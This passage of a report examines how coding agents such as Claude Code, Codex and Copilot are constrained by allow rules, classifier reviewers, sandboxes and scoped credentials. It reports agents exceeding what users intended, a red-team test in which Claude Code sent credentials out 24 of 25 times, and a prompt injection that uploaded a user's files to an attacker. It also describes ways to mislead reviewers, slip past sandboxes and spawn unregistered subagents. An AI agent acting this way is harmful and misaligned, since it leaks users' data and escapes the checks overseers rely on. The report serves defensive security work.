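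Build and test tools have the same problem. The command `npm test` runs whatever test command a JavaScript project's settings specify, and the agent may be able to edit both the settings and the tests. Anthropic warns about tools that set up a programming environment and then run another command inside it, because a rule that allows such a tool with any arguments also allows any command passed to it, including one that deletes the project. Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each inner command.

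Permitting an interpreter can also let an agent bypass rules about files. If a user forbids Claude Code to read a file of passwords, the rule applies to the agent's built-in file tools and to common shell commands that name the file, but not to a Python script that opens it. Anthropic tells users to turn on the sandbox to cover such scripts, because it restricts every process a command starts.

Broad rules are common. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, a share that was growing by about one percentage point a week. It also reports that 5 per cent allow any command, and another 43 per cent have rules for interpreters such as Python that are "essentially equivalent in practice". It isn't clear whether those two figures are percentages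 of all users or only of those who had written rules. In the first case, nearly half of all users had in effect allowed every command, and in the second, about a quarter had.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that even inside OpenAI, which makes Codex, a "sizable minority" of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". It also describes a settings file that always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself that had its protections turned off.

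Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews commands in place of the user, ignores allow rules known to let arbitrary code run. These include rules that allow all shell commands, interpreters with any arguments, or package managers' "run" commands. Anthropic concedes that any list of such rules will be incomplete. Microsoft's block list for Windows is also incomplete.

Command rules can fail even when they don't name an interpreter. Security reports, including SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) and Cornelißen's *Coding-Agenten* (2026), found that many agent tools checked something other than what the computer finally executed. Microsoft calls automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and Anthropic says a deny rule covers the way Claude usually writes a command but isn't a boundary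 around the program.

### What the rules are good for

Command rules are still useful against mistakes. GitHub says its rules are meant to avoid changes the user didn't intend, which is much easier than stopping an attacker. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake will normally use an ordinary delete command, and a simple rule will catch it.

Rules also direct a person's attention to the steps that need it. By default, Copilot in Visual Studio Code runs common read-only commands without asking and requires approval for commands that delete files. A person who gets only a few prompts a day, each about something that could do real damage, is fairly likely to read them. This only works if the rules approve routine commands automatically without also approving risky ones.

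Codex can also export logs of the user's prompts, the approval decisions and the results of each tool the agent used. In the invoice task, these logs would let an investigator find the original request and the error that led to the second run, which the launch check can't provide. At OpenAI, when an ordinary security alert reports something unusual, another AI system reads the agent's log and helps the security team distinguish expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from real problems. But logs don't prevent the first accident, and a log of commands and their results can miss what a Python program did without printing anything.

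### How people answer the prompts

All of this depends on somebody reading the requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of them, up from 93 per cent in its earlier article on auto mode. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

These figures suggest that people approve requests carelessly, but don't prove it. Most requests are probably harmless, so a person who read every one carefully might also approve 97 per cent. The comparison with plans doesn't help much, since people may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, but they have little to disagree with in a request to run the tests.

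Anthropic's controlled experiment is better evidence, because the right answer was known. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it was harmless. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

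The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The experiment recorded their decisions but not whether they read the command, and some may have read it without recognising the danger. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces these prompts. Still, the result would have to be very wrong for human approval to look like a dependable control.

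The number of prompts makes reviewing them harder. Trębacz and colleagues report that in a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed approval to leave the sandbox, and an automatic reviewer refused seven of those. A person spending ten seconds on each request would have needed two hours to find the seven. Many people avoid the work by approving everything. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

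### Approval by a classifier

The newer alternative is to have another model answer the prompts. Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making auto mode the default for new sessions on more of its plans. Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides whether a command may leave the sandbox. Copilot offers "assisted permissions", in which a language model assesses each action and passes the doubtful ones to the user, but it starts in manual mode unless the user or organisation has changed the default.

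Unlike prefix rules, a classifier can take the script into account. In auto mode, the invoice task would go roughly as follows. The agent writes duplicates.py without review, because the file is inside its project folder. When the agent asks to run the program, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, including the code it has just written, and judges the code along with the command. After the edit, the classifier judges the new version. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic also withholds the results of earlier commands, because they might contain planted instructions.

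In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent). It caught 800 that the testers had approved and missed six that they had refused. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. That comparison is less convincing, because users chose their own mode and may have used different modes for different kinds of work.

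The classifier did worse in Anthropic's earlier tests. It wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, but it missed 17 per cent (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

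Those nine cases also matter most for an agent doing its ordinary job, because nobody was attacking and the commands looked like reasonable steps towards the goal. Anthropic describes auto mode as a large improvement for people who had turned the prompts off, and "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. The experiment suggests that the second group is small. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions when it makes important changes to live systems.

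Like any scanner, a classifier can't judge every program correctly, and OpenAI is cautious about its own reviewer, Auto-review. Auto-review refused 90.3 per cent of test cases in which an agent overstepped and 99.3 per cent of a set of prompt injections, but testers found ways to mislead it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Auto-review considers only actions that already need approval, so whatever the agent runs inside the sandbox gets no extra check. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do its damage there, or write a harmless-looking request to leave the sandbox.

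## Limiting what an AI agent's approved runtime can reach

If nobody can approve an agent's code in advance, an organisation can still limit what the code can do by running it in a sandbox. The organisation separately decides which credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) the process can use.

An allowlist lets a program *p* run if *p* is in the set *A* of approved programs. A sandbox has a set *R* of permitted actions instead, such as reading a certain folder or connecting to a certain address. The operating system permits an action *a* if and only if

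*a* ∈ *R*.

This rule doesn't depend on the program or its input. The agent in the invoice example can rewrite duplicates.py or switch from Python to Perl without changing *R*. If *R* doesn't include reading the payroll file, no version of the program can read it unless the sandbox has a flaw.

### How the sandboxes work

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox starts each shell command through bubblewrap, a tool that gives the command its own view of the computer. According to Anthropic, the command can by default read almost every file, but can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added. It can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each site's name against a list of permitted domains before forwarding the request. The list starts empty, and in the ordinary manual mode Claude Code asks the user when a command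 needs a new site. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt framework enforces similar limits.

On Linux, seccomp can also restrict a process by filtering its requests to the kernel. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, reports that Codex used seccomp to block network access and used Landlock, another kernel feature, to control which files its commands could change. Claude Code can use seccomp to block Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Some of these sockets give access to powerful services, and Anthropic warns that allowing the one for Docker, which runs software in containers, effectively gives the agent access to the whole machine.

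The limits also apply to every process that a sandboxed command starts. Suppose duplicates.py starts a shell, and the shell starts Perl. A launch check approves each program and leaves it with all the user's permissions, but the sandbox keeps all three within *R*. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes how commands that Codex starts, such as git, package managers and test runners, inherit its sandbox limits in the same way.

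Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Zed differ mainly in their defaults and in what they offer on Windows, where some rely on the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL).

| Tool | Sandbox on by default | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | bubblewrap | Seatbelt | Only inside WSL |
| Codex | Yes | bubblewrap | Seatbelt | OpenAI's own design, or the Linux version inside WSL |
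| Zed | Yes | bubblewrap | Seatbelt | Only inside WSL |

Some parts of an agent may run outside its sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but not the agent's built-in file tools or the add-on programs that connect it to other services. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Administrators can change that setting, and can run the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine to confine the parts the sandbox doesn't cover. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox is effective only if it mediates every relevant effect, much like Anderson's 1972 requirement that a security mechanism run on every access.

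The sandbox also has to protect files that other programs will later run with full permissions. Claude Code therefore stops sandboxed commands from changing its settings or the shell startup files in the project folder. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers flaws reported that year in the sandboxes of leading coding agents.

#### A sandbox for Windows

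Windows had no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains that in September 2025, people using Codex on Windows had to approve nearly every command or let it run without limits. OpenAI considered three existing Windows features and rejected them all:

- AppContainer is meant for apps that know in advance what they need, whereas a coding agent may use any tool a developer would.
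- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, cut off from the user's real files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it.
- Integrity levels would have let Codex write to the project folder only by opening that folder to every other low-trust process on the computer.

OpenAI's first prototype controlled file changes well. It created an artificial identity with permission to write to the project folder, and Codex's commands could change a file only if both the user and this identity had permission. But the prototype limited network access only by changing settings that tools such as git normally follow, so a program that ignored those settings could still connect.

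Windows Firewall could block connections reliably, but it couldn't single out the agent's commands. A rule for Python's program file would have blocked connections from every Python program on the computer, not just the one Codex had started. An allowlist also has difficulty distinguishing the agent's use of Python from any other.

OpenAI limited what its agent could reach by creating two extra Windows accounts, one with network access and one without, and running the agent's commands under them. The firewall blocks all network traffic from the offline account, whichever program sends it. But this setup is more complicated and requires administrator rights.

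### How much sandboxing reduces interruptions

A command that stays inside *R* can run without anyone's approval, so sandboxing also reduces the number of prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. More recently, sandboxed agents in the code editor Cursor reportedly stopped 40 per cent less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tools have different users and defaults.

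Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* gives another reason for the change. Broad allow rules, including some for seemingly harmless commands, had given the agent more permissions than desired, so Cursor decided to build a sandbox instead of a more detailed system of rules.

These figures measure convenience, not safety, since they don't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives better evidence that limits on what an agent's runtime can reach are necessary. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like routine work but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the test 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The model's own safeguards look for actions the user didn't ask for, but here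 the employee had typed the request.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped this attack. Either could have been enough, but Claude Code's default sandbox lets commands read credential files, so on default settings only the network limit could have stopped it. Anthropic advises using both, because without a network limit an agent can send out any secret it can read, and without a file limit it may be able to change the system to regain network access.

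### Broken tools and broad exceptions

Sandboxes break some everyday developer tools. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Most database software can't connect even to a permitted address, because it ignores the sandbox's proxy and tries to connect directly. On macOS, git can't reach a remote repository over SSH. In *Deep dive on sandbox*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, one user called Cursor's sandbox "a useless obstacle" for cloud tools and for tests that involve several systems.

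The usual solution is to exempt some commands from the sandbox. Claude Code, for example, lets users list commands that run outside it with the user's full access. If the list includes an interpreter, or a script that the agent can edit, the sandbox no longer limits the agent's code.

Network exceptions are just as easy to make too broad. Anthropic warns that allowing a large site such as github.com can let an agent send data out, because anyone can have an account there. The proxy normally checks only the site's name and can't read the encrypted request.

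Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, had a similar problem. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service, so the proxy permitted that address. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key to the same service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The sandbox worked as designed and allowed the upload because the address was on the list.

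Anthropic now describes a permitted domain as a "capability grant", meaning it gives the agent every function available at that address. To limit this access, Anthropic made the proxy reject any request to Anthropic's service that doesn't carry the session's own token.

Strong isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine, and the software that companies use to detect attacks on their computers can't inspect what runs there. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

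### Credentials

A sandbox controls which services a process can contact, but the process's credentials determine what it can do there. If the accounts department's agent has a token that can pay invoices, the agent can pay the wrong one without breaking any of the sandbox's rules about files or network addresses.

One precaution is to keep credentials outside the sandbox, as Anthropic does in the cloud version of Claude Code. There, the git program inside the sandbox has only a limited credential, which it presents to a proxy. The proxy checks the request, for example to confirm that the agent is changing only the permitted branch of the project, and then attaches the real token. On a user's own machine, Claude Code can replace a secret with a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to permitted sites. Code in the sandbox can't leak credentials it doesn't have,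 but it can still make any request that the proxy accepts.

The permissions behind the credential also have to be narrow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that most organisations treat agents like service accounts, which programs use to sign in to each other. Developers create credentials for these accounts, store them in configuration files and never review them. An agent with such a credential is riskier than an ordinary program because it chooses its actions while running, based on inputs the developer never saw.

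A narrow credential takes more work to manage than a broad one. An agent looking for duplicate invoices only needs to read one table in the accounts database. Before it can correct them, somebody has to approve write access to that table, and then remember to withdraw it. If staff have to wait a day for access whenever the agent gets a new task, they will probably ask for one token that covers everything.

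### A rule that every agent must be registered

Suppose a company requires every AI agent to be registered with a name, an owner and a purpose before it may run. The administrator might try to enforce this with an allowlist that permits only the registered agents' program files. The allowlist could block some agent programs from other companies, but it wouldn't stop a registered agent from creating another agent.

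The accounts department's registered agent, invoices-1, is a Python program. It keeps a list of messages that begins with its instructions. It sends the list to a language model, carries out any action in the reply, adds the result to the list and repeats. To create a second agent, the program only has to make another list with different instructions and run the same loop on it. Both loops run inside the existing Python process, so no new program starts. The launch check therefore doesn't run, and nothing prompts the company to register the second agent.

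This is an ordinary way to build agents. Claude Code can give part of a task to a subagent, which, according to Anthropic's documentation, runs in the same process and under the same sandbox settings as the session that started it. Checking scripts with the operating system wouldn't reveal subagents either, because the code that starts them can be part of a program the company has already approved.

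The company therefore has to enforce the rule by controlling access to the things an agent needs. Both agents need a model and credentials for the company's systems. Suppose the sandbox permits only one model service, and both that service and the accounts database accept only registered identities. The second agent has no registered identity of its own, so it can act only with the credentials of invoices-1.

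| Event | What the launch check evaluates | What the model service and database record |
|---|---|---|
| invoices-1 starts | Python and its libraries | invoices-1 signs in |
| invoices-1 calls the model | Nothing | A request from invoices-1 |
| The second agent's loop starts | Nothing | Nothing |
| The second agent calls the model | Nothing | A request from invoices-1 |
| The second agent changes an invoice | Nothing | A change by invoices-1 |
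| An administrator revokes the access of invoices-1 | Nothing | Refused requests from both agents, all under the name invoices-1 |

#### What this secures

An unregistered agent can now use only the access that a registered agent shares with it. If an unregistered agent using the access of invoices-1 starts altering the wrong invoices, the administrator can revoke that access without knowing that two agents share it, and the model service and database will reject requests from both.

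*AI Identity* (2026) cites an industry group's advice that an authoritative registry should name an owner for every identity an organisation issues. The company would then know whom to ask about invoices-1, because its owner would be responsible for everything done with its credentials, whichever loop used them.

If the database accepts a token until it expires, and tokens last ten minutes, both agents may be able to keep changing invoices for up to ten minutes after revocation. They can also keep running code on the local machine until somebody stops the Python process, which again stops both agents.

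The scheme also depends on the network limits. Without them, the second agent could use an employee's private model account, and the company would have no record of its requests. Even allowing only one model service may not be enough if outsiders can also have accounts there, as the attacker did in the Cowork case. The proxy has to reject every credential except the one the company issued.

#### What it doesn't secure

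The company can't count its agents from these records. Two loops might look like two conversations at the model service, but a single agent can also have several conversations. An investigator who wants to know which agent changed an invoice will find only the name invoices-1.

The scheme also doesn't cover models that run locally. A model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are stored in data files, and an approved copy of Python can load them without starting another program. Such models no longer need special equipment. In November 2026, Willison published a post about using Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. An employee could run an unregistered agent this way, and the model service would have no record of it.

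That agent would still have no credentials for the accounts database, unless it ran inside a process that had them. It could read and change any file in its sandbox, or any of the employee's files if it had no sandbox. Blocking downloads of model weights would make such an agent harder to run, but the company can't easily do that on machines where people develop AI software.

### Official guidance on agent identity

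Governments began to recommend similar controls in 2026. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from cyber security agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), also advises organisations to consider simpler solutions than an agent for repetitive tasks, since they may carry less risk.

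According to a summary by jcmunera, the guidance recommends that organisations keep a trusted registry of authorised agents, compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it. The guidance also recommends using short-lived credentials and withdrawing privileges as soon as a subtask ends.

Refusing access works in the invoice example because the second agent can't get into the database on its own. Comparing the registry with the running agents works less well because the two agents look like one process with one key.

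The guidance also recommends attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code before it does anything privileged. This should expose an altered copy of invoices-1. But the genuine program would pass even while running a second loop, because its code hasn't changed.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets the more demanding goal of establishing "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". It recommends credentials that expire and that an agent can't transfer. It also asks cloud platforms to tie credentials to the environment where the agent runs, so that stolen ones don't work elsewhere. That would stop the second agent from using invoices-1's token on another machine. But it wouldn't distinguish between two agents in the same environment, so the records in the example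 would still fall short of the goal.

Standards are at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft plan for work at NIST. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on how to identify and authorise agents, audit their actions and prove afterwards who took them. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper received more than 600 formal responses, and NIST was planning a project to demonstrate the technology.

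It isn't settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user. Anthropic expects a mixture of the two. Claude Cowork already works somewhat like this, because the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine and each session gets a more limited token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's access.

To count the second agent separately, the company would have to give it its own credential. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes giving each agent a key and a mandate, which records the services it may use, the actions it may take and when its permission expires. An agent can give another agent a narrower task if its mandate allows, but the new agent's mandate can't include anything the parent's doesn't. In the example, invoices-1 could create a helper that may read invoices but not change them. The database would record the helper under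 its own identity, and an administrator could stop it without stopping invoices-1.

This still depends on invoices-1 requesting the credential. It has little reason to, since the helper can't gain any access that invoices-1 lacks, and sharing the existing token is easier. Developers could write agent software that requests a new credential for every loop it starts, but the company would have to rely on that software to do so, just as it relies on PowerShell to check each script before running it.
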